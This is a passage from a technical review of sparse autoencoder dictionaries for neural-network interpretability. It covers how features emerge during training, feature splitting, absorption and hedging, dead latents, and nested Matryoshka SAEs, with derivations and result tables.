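This head start doesn't explain everything. In *How LLMs Learn*, Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) trained a separate SAE on the middle layer of each of six checkpoints of a Japanese–English model with 1.8 billion parameters, and classified 100 latents from each by hand. Early in training, most latents were uninterpretable. Token-level latents became more common up to the middle of training, and concept-level latents increased after that. For example, one latent at step 10,000 fired on the word "known", while another at the end of training fired on passages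 in either language that define a term.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, studied latents that help a model choose the right verb form, as in "the keys are". They trained a crosscoder on three checkpoints of a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, taken after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens (the first two are at about steps 500 and 2,000). For each latent, they estimated how much removing it would weaken the model's preference for the correct verb at each checkpoint. The table gives each checkpoint's share of the total effect for some of these latents.

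| What the latent detects | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word piece "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The model relied on particular words and word pieces first, and on classes of words later. These shares measure a latent's importance for one task, so the model may have represented prepositions long before it used them to choose verbs. Even so, all three studies found that latents for specific words tend to appear before latents for the groups those words belong to, which is the reverse of coarse to fine.

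The absence of a general latent doesn't show that the network lacks the general distinction, though. Suppose an early checkpoint represents "dog" as (3, 1, 0), "cat" as (3, −1, 0), "oak" as (−3, 0, 1) and "rose" as (−3, 0, −1). The first number separates animals from plants and is by far the largest difference between the words. But an SAE with four latents can reconstruct every word perfectly by giving each one its own latent, with only one active at a time. Its dictionary would then contain no "animal" latent.

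### Direct tests of word categories

To avoid this problem, some researchers skip the dictionary and test the network's vectors directly for categories. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) examined the readout, the matrix that converts a language model's final hidden state into a score for every token. Each token has its own row in this matrix. Using only these rows, they trained classifiers to recognise 35 broad categories, such as nouns for animals, from WordNet, a database of English words.

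In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, median accuracy rose from 50%, which is chance, to 87% at the end of training. All 35 categories became recognisable by step 1,000. Broad categories therefore form very early, around the time Ge et al. saw most latents begin to appear. He et al. didn't test narrower categories such as kinds of dog, so those might form just as early.

Their main result is that a model's outputs can understate what it has learned. After "The keys to the cabinet", the model should predict "are" rather than "is". At training step 512 of the largest Pythia model they tested, a classifier could tell almost perfectly from the hidden state whether the subject was singular or plural, but the model's choice of verb was no better than chance because its readout couldn't yet use that information. Mistakes in image classification are outputs too, so AlexNet may have represented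 some narrow distinctions before its mistakes reflected them.

Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, used an artificial language to directly test the order in which a model learns categories. Every sentence contains one word from each of four categories, in the order M, N, P, Q. Category P divides into P₁ and P₂, and P₁ divides again into P₁₁ and P₁₂. Q divides similarly, but N divides only once. Words must match at every level, so a word from N₁ can only precede one from P₁, and a word from P₁₁ can only precede one from Q₁₁. An unrelated word at the beginning or end of each sentence stops the model from relying on fixed positions.

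Wang and colleagues trained a transformer for 150,000 steps and examined its vectors for all P and Q words every 1,000 steps. By step 24,000, the words had formed two clusters, P and Q, with no visible structure inside them. The middle categories had separated by step 69,000 and the narrowest by step 134,000. This is the clearest evidence of coarse-to-fine learning in a language model. However, they reduced the vectors to two dimensions for plotting, which could hide small differences within a large cluster.

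They also tracked the predictions of 100 models by adding up the probability that each model assigned to the correct broad, middle and narrow categories. These categories are nested, so a broad one always receives at least as much probability as a narrow one inside it. The separation of the word vectors is therefore better evidence of order.

In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) taught Pythia and OLMo 2 models an invented hierarchy. They arranged eight made-up entities in a tree with three levels, where entities on the same branch shared properties. The text about these entities stated only facts about individual ones, such as "bisder gruffles deakly", and never named the categories. The researchers mixed these facts into the models' ordinary training text for 5,000 steps.

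The models' activations came to reflect the tree, and were more similar for entities that shared a deeper category. A clustering method recovered the whole tree from a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The models also extended a new property from one entity to its nearest relative more readily than to distant ones. When the researchers removed the shared properties from the text, this difference disappeared. Ordinary language-model training can therefore produce a hierarchy of categories, but these results don't show which branches separated first.

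Larger models memorised individual facts faster but showed less of this preference for near relatives. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a small model can't store every fact separately fast enough, so it relies more on shared categories. If they are right, coarse-to-fine learning may be weaker in large models than in the small ones that most of these experiments use. But all the models trained on the same amount of invented text, and larger ones may simply need more examples.

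### Frequency or generality

General categories also have more examples. Every corgi is a dog, so a network sees at least as many dogs as corgis. It might therefore learn about dogs first because it has seen more of them, rather than because the category is more general.

Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, found that a word's frequency strongly affects how early its vector settles. They analysed the vectors that represent individual words in 339 checkpoints of two models, Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B. Within 10,000 steps, the distances between words in Pythia matched human judgements of similarity about as well as they ever would. Frequent words and function words, such as "the" and "of", settled into their final arrangement first, while rare words kept traces of their random starting positions. One reason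 is that a word's input vector receives a training signal only when the word appears in the text. The vector for "dog" would therefore settle before the vector for "corgi" even if the model had not learned that corgis are dogs.

He and colleagues checked whether frequency could explain the categories in Pythia's readout. From step 512 onwards, a classifier given the readout rows did better than one given only each token's frequency, length and similar information. They also shuffled the category labels among tokens with similar characteristics. By step 1,000, all 35 real categories were easier to recognise than at least 95% of the shuffled ones. Frequency therefore doesn't account for the categories themselves. But all 35 are broad, so these controls can't show whether frequency determines the order in which the model learns broad and narrow categories.

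Wang and colleagues' artificial language comes closer to separating the two explanations. Its dataset contains every permitted combination of words except for the 5% of sentences the researchers held back, so the words in the four main categories occur almost equally often. The broad categories still formed first, which rules out word frequency as the cause.

The patterns themselves are not equally common, however. Every sentence follows the order M, N, P, Q, while half contain the sequence N₁P₁ and a quarter contain P₁₁Q₁₁. Broader patterns also improve prediction more. Knowing the middle category halves the possible words at both P and Q, which reduces the prediction error by one bit at each position. Knowing the narrow category halves the possible words again, but only at Q. The model may have learned the middle categories earlier because they reduced the error twice as much.

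In the linear theory, frequency and generality both affect the order of learning through the singular values. To separate their effects, an experiment would need a narrow distinction among common items and a broad distinction among rare ones. The theory predicts that the network would then learn the narrow distinction first, as in the earlier example where canaries and salmon made up 90% of the data. Sobotka and colleagues' invented hierarchy would suit this test because the researchers control how often each fact appears. None of these experiments makes that comparison, so they don't yet show that generality matters apart from frequency and usefulness for prediction.

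### Order over layers

"Early" can also refer to a layer near the input, rather than a time near the start of training. The two orders coincided in AlexNet, where Alsallakh and colleagues found that the early layers, which already separated broad groups, changed little after the first two epochs. The deeper layers, which separated narrower groups, took longer to settle.

In *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on several layers of DINOv2, a fully trained image model, and compared the latents with the ImageNet hierarchy. The latents reflected relations between general and specific categories. The class token, a vector that summarises the whole image, carried more category information at each successive layer. Because the study covers only the finished network, it doesn't show when the network learned each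 category. A category that is easier to read from a late layer than from an early one may still have been learned early in training.

The choice of layer can also affect when features appear to emerge in training. In the smaller Pythia model, Ge and colleagues found that most latents in the first two layers were present before training, whereas most in the middle layers emerged during it. A researcher who looked only at the first layers would therefore date many features much earlier. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) compared SAE features across checkpoints, layers and model sizes separately. It found clear points in training at which features for particular subjects emerged. Across layers, however, some semantic features unexpectedly became active again, so depth isn't a reliable substitute for training time.

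### Consequences for dictionaries

Even firm evidence that networks learn coarse distinctions first would not show that a dictionary should do the same, because a finished network holds all levels of a hierarchy at once. The network's learning order would matter more if the dictionary grew while the network was still training. Xu and colleagues come close to this with SAE-Track, although their dictionary stays the same size. Their results suggest that a growing dictionary would often have to add a general latent after the specific ones beneath it. It would also have to keep correcting its existing latents. Ge and colleagues found that the directions of most features before and after step 1,000 were almost perpendicular, and that they continued to rotate afterwards, but more slowly. A latent fixed at step 500 would therefore soon point the wrong way. Training on a finished network avoids this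 problem because the activations no longer change, but the best order for adding latents then has to be found by experimenting on dictionaries themselves.

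## What goes wrong when a dictionary is too small or too large?

Researchers have mostly studied dictionary size by training separate SAEs of different sizes on the same activations and comparing their latents. Small dictionaries miss some features and mix related ones together. Large dictionaries break general concepts into pieces, and some of their latents may never fire. A growing dictionary could have both sets of problems because it starts small and becomes large.

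### Feature splitting

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents on a one-layer transformer. The smallest dictionary had a single latent for base64, a format that encodes data as letters and digits. The middle one had three base64 latents. One fired mostly on letters, another mostly on digits, and the third seemed arbitrary until the researchers decoded the strings it fired on and found ordinary text. The largest dictionary had many more base64 latents.

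This is called feature splitting. It also happened to the latent for "the" in mathematical writing. The smallest dictionary had one such latent, while the largest had separate latents for "the" in machine learning, where the model predicts words like "dataset" next, and in abstract algebra, where it predicts words like "subgroup". The finer latents therefore reflected real differences in the model's predictions.

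Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of "true features", many of them in tight clusters of similar directions. A smaller dictionary would represent the same features with less specific latents, so it could serve as a summary of the model. If so, growing a dictionary would mainly mean refining its existing latents. But they also observed that the refinement was more complex than a tree, because latents in a smaller dictionary could merge as well as split in the next larger one.

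### New latents and finer versions of old ones

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether larger dictionaries only refine smaller ones. They trained eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 latents each, on one layer of GPT-2 Small. For each latent in a larger SAE, they found the decoder direction in a smaller SAE with the highest cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones). They called the latent novel if this similarity was below 0.7, and otherwise a reconstruction latent, meaning a copy or variant of something the smaller SAE already had.

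Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 (43%) were novel compared with the smallest, and 879 (57%) were reconstruction latents. For example, a latent for the phrase "make sure" had no close match among the 768 latents of the smallest SAE, while a latent for the word "with" had a near-perfect match. Random variation between training runs explains little of this difference, because 94% of latents had a match in a comparison of two SAEs of the same size.

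The researchers checked these labels by "stitching", which means inserting latents from one SAE into another. If a latent carries new information, adding it to the smaller SAE should reduce the reconstruction error. If it repeats old information, the smaller SAE will count that information twice and the error should rise. Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier post on the same experiments, give the results for each latent:

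| Type of latent | Reduced the error | Increased the error |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction | 281 | 598 |

The label doesn't match the effect on the error for about a fifth of the latents, so the 43% is only a rough estimate. The post's summary gives about 35% novel and 65% similar. The threshold of 0.7 is also a judgement based on the data, and Leask and colleagues lowered it to 0.4 for SAEs trained on another model, Gemma 2. Even so, adding all 657 novel latents reduced the smaller SAE's error by almost 10%. Small dictionaries therefore leave some things out altogether, so a method that grows a dictionary only by splitting existing latents would miss part of what a larger one finds.

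Reconstruction latents mainly make the dictionary sparser. When Leask and colleagues replaced groups of latents in a smaller SAE with the corresponding reconstruction latents from a larger one, fewer latents fired on each input, but the error usually rose slightly. They could turn one SAE into the next size up in small steps by first adding novel latents and then making these swaps.

Some latents in the larger dictionary each resembled several latents in the smaller one, which suggests that they were combinations of those latents. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough to describe any coloured shape, but two must fire each time. With nine latents, one for each combination, only one must fire. A sparsity penalty favours the nine, even though a "blue square" latent adds no information beyond "blue" and "square".

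Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of a 49,152-latent SAE. The second SAE decomposed a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. Its 2,304 latents resembled those of an ordinary SAE of similar size, so many fine latents seem to be combinations of coarse ones. However, it captured only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so it missed much of what distinguishes the fine latents. The Einstein latent also has several possible parents, which a tree can't represent because it gives each latent only one.

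### Latents that go unused

Increasing the size also helps less as the dictionary grows. In the GPT-2 SAEs, doubling the dictionary from 768 to 1,536 latents reduced the reconstruction error by 18%, while doubling it from 49,152 to 98,304 reduced it by 6%.

In some cases, most of the extra latents never fire. *ELROND* (Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2026) used SAEs to explore the different images that a generator can produce from the same prompt. The researchers trained dictionaries of six sizes for the concept "monster", always with 32 latents active at a time, and counted the latents that fired at least once.

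| Dictionary size | Latents that fired | Share of dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1,497 | 73.1% |
| 4,096 | 2,228 | 54.4% |
| 8,192 | 3,151 | 38.5% |
| 16,384 | 4,488 | 27.4% |
| 32,768 | 6,523 | 19.9% |
| 65,536 | 9,228 | 14.1% |

A dictionary 32 times as large had only about six times as many latents in use. But the test was narrow. The dictionaries were trained on only 50,000 examples, fewer than the number of latents in the largest one. These examples were gradients showing how to change the word's vector to make one image more like another, rather than the network's activations. Gao and colleagues trained on much more varied data and took measures against dead latents, and even their largest dictionary had few of them.

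*Med-SegLens* (2026) found a similar trade-off in a model that outlines structures in medical images. It compared dictionaries 8, 16 and 32 times as large as the activation vector. The smallest produced broad latents that were hard to interpret, while the largest produced split latents and many dead ones. The middle size worked best, but that result applies to one kind of model and one training method.

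The sparsity penalty also affects how many latents an SAE uses. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) trained a small network on three simple logic tasks, which limited the number of meaningful features it could have. With a moderate penalty, the number of features in the SAE levelled off as the dictionary grew from half to 16 times the size of the network's hidden layer. With a weak penalty, the number kept rising, which the paper attributes to splitting. The strongest penalty suppressed the features entirely. Such a plateau could be used to decide when to stop growing a dictionary, but only if the penalty is suitable.

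### How sparsity causes absorption

Feature absorption is harder to notice than splitting because the general latent survives but fails to fire on some inputs it should cover. It follows from the SAE's loss whenever a child feature appears only with its parent. Let $p$ and $c$ be perpendicular unit vectors, where $p$ is the direction for "dog" and $c$ is the direction that "corgi" adds to it. Each input is $p + c$ for a corgi or $p$ for any other dog.

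A dictionary with two latents can reconstruct both inputs perfectly in two ways. It can have separate directions $p$ and $c$, so that both latents fire on a corgi. Or it can have the directions $p$ and $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$, where the $\sqrt{2}$ gives the merged direction a length of 1. The merged latent then reconstructs the corgi without the other latent, by firing with the value $\sqrt{2}$.

| Dictionary | Latents active on $p$ | Latents active on $p + c$ | L1 cost on $p + c$ |
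|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ and $c$ | 1 | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| $p$ and $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$ | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |

Both versions give the same reconstruction, so the sparsity penalty favours the merged one. The merged version requires the dog latent to be inactive on corgis, so the latent's encoder direction becomes $p - c$, which gives 1 on $p$ and 0 on $p + c$. The latent then seems to mean "dog" but actually means "dog, except corgis".

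A dictionary that starts with clean latents can also drift into this solution gradually. If a share $\delta$ of the parent moves into the child latent, the dog latent has the value $1 - \delta$ on a corgi, and the corgi latent has the direction $(c + \delta p)/\sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$ and the value $\sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$. The reconstruction stays perfect, and the L1 cost is

$$1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}.$$

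This falls steadily from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to 1.62 at $\delta = 0.5$ and 1.41 at $\delta = 1$. Gradient descent therefore has a downhill path from separate latents to full absorption. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this result in which decoder directions can have any length.

TopK has no L1 penalty but creates a similar incentive. If only one latent can fire, the dictionary with separate latents can reconstruct only half of the corgi's activation, while the merged one can reconstruct all of it. If every dog in the data belonged to a breed with its own merged latent, the general dog latent would never fire. The dictionary would then represent dogs only by breed, so complete splitting is an extreme case of absorption.

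*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives a more general condition from the optimal solutions to the sparse coding problem. An optimal dictionary tends to keep two features separate if switching one off doesn't change the range of values the other can take. A parent feature and its child, such as "dog" and "corgi", don't meet this condition, because an input without a dog can't contain a corgi.

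### Measuring absorption in language models

Chanin and colleagues first confirmed the effect in SAEs trained on four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned each one correctly. When one feature (the child) occurred only with another (the parent), the SAE absorbed the parent into the child's latent but learned the two unrelated features correctly.

They then studied spelling, because the first letter of a word is easy to check. "Starts with S" is a parent of every word beginning with S. They prompted Gemma 2 2B for the first letter of a word and trained linear classifiers to read that letter from the model's activations. They compared these classifiers with the latents of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the same model.

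One SAE had a latent that appeared to mean "starts with S", but on the word "short", a latent for "short" fired instead. The "short" latent pointed only about a fifth as much in the classifier's "starts with S" direction as the main latent did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. When the researchers removed that part of its direction, the latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling. The "short" latent was therefore carrying "starts with S" information that the model used, in place of the main latent.

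To measure how often this happens, Chanin and colleagues:

1. found the latent or latents that best identify each letter, adding another latent only if it improved the classification score by more than 0.03;
2. collected words on which all of these latents stayed silent but the linear classifier gave the right letter;
3. estimated how much each active latent contributed to the model's answer;
4. counted a case as absorption if the most important latent pointed at least slightly in the letter's direction and had a clearly larger effect than any other.

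The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the classifier got right. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones and others they trained on Llama and Qwen models. The rate was higher in larger dictionaries and in sparser ones, as the derivation suggests.

The measure probably misses many cases. It doesn't count a parent that fires weakly instead of not at all, or a group of latents that absorb the parent together. It also stops working after layer 17, since by then the model has copied the letter to another position in the text. Spelling is an unusual hierarchy, with only 26 parents and very many specific children, so the rates may not carry over to concepts like "dog".

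Splitting alone can be harmless compared with absorption. One SAE had separate latents for words starting with a capital L and words starting with a lowercase l, and a researcher who finds both has the whole concept. With absorption, a latent fails to fire on some examples of its concept. These exceptions follow no obvious rule, and a researcher can't find them by looking at the examples on which the latent fires most strongly.

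### Hedging in small dictionaries

Making the dictionary smaller reduces absorption but causes a different problem. Suppose the inputs are the same, with three quarters equal to $p$ and one quarter equal to $p + c$, but the SAE has only one latent. It has no output offset, which could otherwise represent $p$ because every input contains it. It also has no sparsity penalty, so training minimizes only the reconstruction error.

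We might expect the latent to learn $p$. But the direction with the smallest squared error is the one along which the inputs are largest on average, which is the leading eigenvector of

$$\mathbb{E}[xx^\top] = \tfrac{3}{4}\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix} + \tfrac{1}{4}\begin{bmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}1&0.25\\0.25&0.25\end{bmatrix}.$$

The first coordinate is the amount of $p$ and the second is the amount of $c$. The largest eigenvalue is 1.08, and its eigenvector is about $0.96p + 0.29c$. The "dog" latent therefore already contains part of "corgi".

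| Direction of the latent | Error on $p$ | Error on $p + c$ | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| $0.96p + 0.29c$ | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.17 |

The mixed direction adds a small error on most dogs but greatly reduces the error on corgis. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) named this effect. In its test, the child was present in a fifth of the parent's appearances, and the latent pointed about a quarter as strongly towards the child as towards the parent, close to the 0.24 that the calculation above gives for that frequency. A stronger L1 penalty didn't help, because adding some of the child's direction doesn't make the latent fire on any more inputs.

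Hedging can occur without a hierarchy, since any correlation between features may cause it. If two features tend not to occur together, the latent for one contains a negative amount of the other. If they tend to occur together but can also occur separately, a strong enough L1 penalty can prevent their latents from mixing them. The table compares hedging with absorption.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
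|---|---|---|
| Cause | Pressure for sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Latents available | One for each feature | Too few for all the features |
| Relation needed | Parent and child | Any correlation |
| Effect on the parent latent | Doesn't fire on some children | Direction contains part of the child |
| Worst in | Large dictionaries | Small dictionaries |

Some hedging may be acceptable. Bussmann and Leask report that the 768-latent GPT-2 dictionary has one latent for all the days of the week, while the 49,152-latent one has latents for individual days. The general latent's direction is close to the average of the individual ones. The calculation above would give that average if the days were equally common and every input in this group named exactly one, and it seems a reasonable way to represent "day of the week". Hedging does more harm when one child is much more common than the others.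 For example, a dog latent with a large corgi component would be a poor tool for making a model talk about dogs in general.

To measure hedging in a real model, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B for 250 million tokens, then added 64 latents to each and trained for another 250 million. They also continued training a copy of each SAE without the new latents. If the old latents had been mixing in features that now had their own latents, training the extended SAE should remove those features from the old latents' directions. The researchers measured how far the old latents had moved along the new latents' directions, compared with the copy, and subtracted the movement expected along random directions.

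The tested dictionaries ranged from 128 to 65,536 latents. Hedging was much worse in those with 4,096 latents or fewer. Larger dictionaries had less hedging, but it did not reach zero at any size. Sparsity affected hedging less than size did, although BatchTopK SAEs showed more hedging than SAEs with an L1 penalty.

### Consequences for a growing dictionary

The plan to learn clean general concepts in a small dictionary and then add details therefore has a serious flaw. Hedging is worst in the first stage, so its general latents are likely to contain parts of features that don't have their own latents yet. Nested training reduces absorption but has the same weakness, because its first latents act as a small dictionary.

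Freezing the general latents before adding new ones would preserve the mistake. Suppose the first latent has learned $0.96p + 0.29c$. A new latent can complete the reconstruction of $p + c$, but $p$ then keeps its error of 0.08, because removing the unwanted $c$ would require a latent with a negative value. The new latent could correct $p$ instead, but that would leave the larger error on $p + c$. At best, the average error falls from 0.17 to 0.06, whereas two latents trained together could bring it to zero.

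If the old latents keep learning, they can correct themselves. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added one latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents, and the new latent learned to fire on web page code that loads style sheets. Among the old latents, one for "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link style sheets, lost the largest part of the new latent's direction. We would expect this if the general latent had been used in place of the missing specific one.

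But further training also allows absorption. Once the parent and child have separate latents, the sparsity penalty can push the parent towards "dog, except corgis", with the loss falling along the way. Freezing the parent's decoder direction wouldn't prevent this, because in full absorption that direction is still $p$ and only the encoder has changed. Freezing both the encoder and the decoder direction would prevent it if the parent were already clean, because the parent would contribute exactly $p$ to every corgi and the new latent would have to learn $c$.

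A growing dictionary therefore needs to keep training its general latents until their children have separated from them, and then protect the general latents from absorption. The right time to switch may differ between latents, since even the largest dictionaries tested had some hedging.

### Do trained dictionaries reach these solutions?

The derivations find the directions with the lowest loss for two features, but training a large dictionary may not lead to them. In September 2026, Alexis Plascencia tested this in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, using artificial data with 256 features in 64 dimensions. Plascencia trained 20 SAEs for each of ten combinations of L1 penalty, dictionary size and the share of features that formed parent–child pairs, which ranged from none to all.

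A run counted as full recovery if each of the 256 features had its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. It counted as merging if any latent was almost exactly a combination of two features. None of the 200 SAEs met either criterion. Their reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the typical feature's closest latent had a similarity of only about 0.5 to 0.7. Even in the best of the ten combinations tested, only 3.6% of features had a match on average.

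Doubling the training length for one combination changed the result very little. Another 3,300 SAEs, trained with the usual small random batches, also produced no full recovery and no merging. The share of features in parent–child pairs had little effect. In the main experiment, increasing the dictionary from 256 to 512 latents raised the share of matched features from 0.1% to 3.6%, so even a dictionary with one latent for every feature may be too small in practice.

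This challenges any argument that assumes trained SAEs find the best possible dictionary. It doesn't refute the evidence for absorption in language models, which Chanin and colleagues measured directly in trained SAEs. Plascencia's definition of merging is also strict, excluding latents that combine a parent with two of its children or contain a little of many features.

The conditions were also difficult for an SAE. On average, up to eight features were active at once, in only 64 dimensions. The SAEs used a plain L1 penalty, without TopK or any measures against dead latents. They activated roughly 75 to 120 latents per input, counting extremely weak activations. That is more than the number of dimensions, so they could reconstruct the data well without finding the real features. By comparison, Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs used about 40 latents for activations with 768 dimensions. The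 theoretical prediction of merging also covers only two features and assumes an ideal encoder that always finds the best latent values. Plascencia's result may therefore be weak evidence about sparser SAEs, and nobody has yet run the same test on TopK or nested dictionaries.

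## Can a dictionary of fixed size be ordered from general to specific?

A growing dictionary needs general latents that stay intact when specific ones are added. The methods in this area all pursue the same goal without adding latents during training. They train a full-size dictionary with a loss that depends on the order of its latents. This greatly reduces absorption, but it makes reconstruction slightly worse and leaves hedging in the general latents.

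### Ordered codes before sparse autoencoders

The idea goes back to nested dropout, which Rippel, Gelbart and Adams introduced in *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout* (2014). They worked with ordinary autoencoders, which compress an input into $K$ numbers and then reconstruct it. For each training example, the method draws a random number $b$ and removes every unit after the $b$-th. The loss is the average over these cut-offs,

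$$C = \sum_{b=1}^{K} p(b)\, \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:b} \rVert_2^2,$$

where $p(b)$ is the probability of stopping at unit $b$ and $\hat{x}_{1:b}$ is the reconstruction from the first $b$ units. The first unit is always present, so it has to be useful alone. A later unit can rely on all the units before it.

Rippel and colleagues proved that this fixes the order completely for an autoencoder with a linear decoder. If the decoder directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the units learn the principal components of the data, which are the directions of greatest variance, in order from largest to smallest. The ordering requires no trade-off here because the best five directions include the best four, so one solution minimizes every term of the loss. Sparse dictionaries have no such guarantee, so ordering them usually involves a trade-off.

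Late units learn slowly under nested dropout because few random draws reach them. With the distribution Rippel and colleagues used in one experiment, only about one draw in 200 went beyond unit 50, and about three in 100,000 reached unit 100. Their remedy, unit sweeping, freezes each unit once it has converged and continues training the rest. In a 100-unit autoencoder trained on small photographs, the learned patterns became finer from the first unit to the last.

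Unit sweeping resembles coarse-to-fine growth because the units settle one after another, but all 100 units exist from the start. Freezing is also safer for principal components than for SAE latents. Finding the fifth component doesn't change the best first four, whereas the hedging experiments showed that adding latents to an SAE changes what the old ones should be.

In 2022, Kusupati and colleagues introduced Matryoshka representation learning, which trains a network to produce a vector whose first few entries work as a short summary and whose longer prefixes give more detail. For classification, each chosen prefix length has its own linear classifier, and training minimizes a weighted sum of their losses. Unlike nested dropout, which draws one cut-off at a time, this method trains all the chosen lengths at every step.

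### How a nested dictionary works

Bussmann and colleagues applied the same principle to SAEs. They choose a set $M$ of prefix sizes, the largest of which is the whole dictionary, and minimize

$$L(x) = \sum_{m \in M} \lVert x - (W_{\text{dec}}^{1:m} f_{1:m}(x) + b_{\text{dec}}) \rVert_2^2 + \alpha L_{\text{aux}}.$$

Here $f_{1:m}(x)$ contains the values of the first $m$ latents, $W_{\text{dec}}^{1:m}$ contains their directions, and $L_{\text{aux}}$ is the usual extra loss term to discourage dead latents. With five prefixes, a latent in the first block contributes to five reconstructions, while a latent in the last block contributes to one.

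The encoder runs once for all the prefixes. BatchTopK selects the active latents from the whole dictionary, and each prefix uses the selected latents within it. After training, a fixed threshold replaces BatchTopK, so whether a latent fires no longer depends on the other latents or inputs in the batch. A researcher can then use the dictionary cut to any of the trained sizes.

The dog and corgi example shows why this discourages absorption. As before, let $p$ be the direction for "dog" and $c$ what "corgi" adds, and suppose that the smaller prefix contains the dog latent but not the corgi latent. If the dog latent doesn't fire on corgis, the smaller prefix can't reconstruct them at all, and its squared error is $\lVert p + c \rVert^2 = 2$. If the dog latent fires, the error is 1. The full dictionary can reconstruct a corgi perfectly in either case. Letting the corgi latent take over the dog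 latent's role therefore doesn't increase an ordinary SAE's reconstruction error, but it does increase a nested SAE's error on the smaller prefix.

This protection applies only if a prefix ends between the parent and the child. If both latents are in the same block, every term of the loss includes either both or neither, and the loss favors absorption as much as it does in an ordinary SAE. Drawing new prefix lengths for each batch reduces this problem by moving the boundaries, but a boundary will still rarely fall between two latents that are close together in the ordering.

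The loss also rewards latents for reducing error, and the latent that reduces error most isn't always the most general. Suppose a dog feature appears in 10% of inputs with strength 1, and an additional corgi feature appears in 1% with strength 4. The dog feature contributes $0.1 \times 1^2 = 0.1$ to the average squared length of the activations, and the corgi feature contributes $0.01 \times 4^2 = 0.16$. Training could then place the corgi latent before the dog latent, and the corgi latent could still absorb the dog feature.

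### Results of nested training

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with a known hierarchy of 20 features in 20 dimensions, where each child feature appeared only with its parent. They trained an ordinary SAE and a nested one, both with 20 latents. In the ordinary SAE, parent latents stopped firing when their children were present, but in the nested SAE they kept firing. The nested SAE's decoder directions also nearly matched the true features, with only slight mixing. This was an easy case, because the dictionary had exactly one latent for each feature.

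They then looked for the same effect in a small language model trained on simple children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one that fired on words for girls and women, such as "she", "her" and "girl", and on names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent often did not fire on "Lily" and "Sue", which now had latents of their own. A nested SAE with 25,000 latents had latents for both names and also kept a general latent that still fired on them. This example shows what the method is meant to achieve, but it is a single case the researchers picked.

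The main experiment used Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of 65,536 latents and prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The researchers trained on 500 million tokens and measured absorption with the first-letter spelling test. These are the results at an L0 of 40:

| | Nested SAE | BatchTopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |

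The reduction in absorption is very large compared with the loss of accuracy. Some loss was to be expected, because absorption lets an SAE describe an input with fewer latents. At higher values of L0, the language model also predicted the next token about equally well when activations reconstructed by either kind of SAE were used in place of the originals.

The nested SAEs were also clearly better at removing one concept without disturbing others. Most of their scores improved or held steady as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while the scores of other designs often fell. On a model trained only on chess games, however, the nested SAEs were no better than the others at recovering the positions on the board, and were slightly worse when many latents were active.

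In another dictionary of 36,864 latents, 22 of the 32 latents active on an average input were among the first 2,304, which make up 6% of the dictionary. This fits the aim of placing widely applicable concepts first, although frequent firing doesn't prove that a latent represents a general concept.

The number of prefixes matters more than whether their lengths are fixed or random. With three prefixes instead of five, the SAE preserved the language model's predictions better but had more absorption. With ten, absorption was slightly lower than with five, but the predictions and the interpretability of the latents were much worse. Random lengths gave similar results to fixed lengths but scored slightly lower on some tests, so Bussmann and colleagues used fixed lengths for Gemma.

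Training with five prefixes took about 50% longer than training an ordinary SAE. Training the five sizes separately would require 118,784 latents in total, 1.8 times as many as the largest dictionary has. If training time is proportional to the number of latents, nesting reduces it by only about a sixth, so its main advantage is still that it produces one dictionary instead of several.

### Hedging in the first latents

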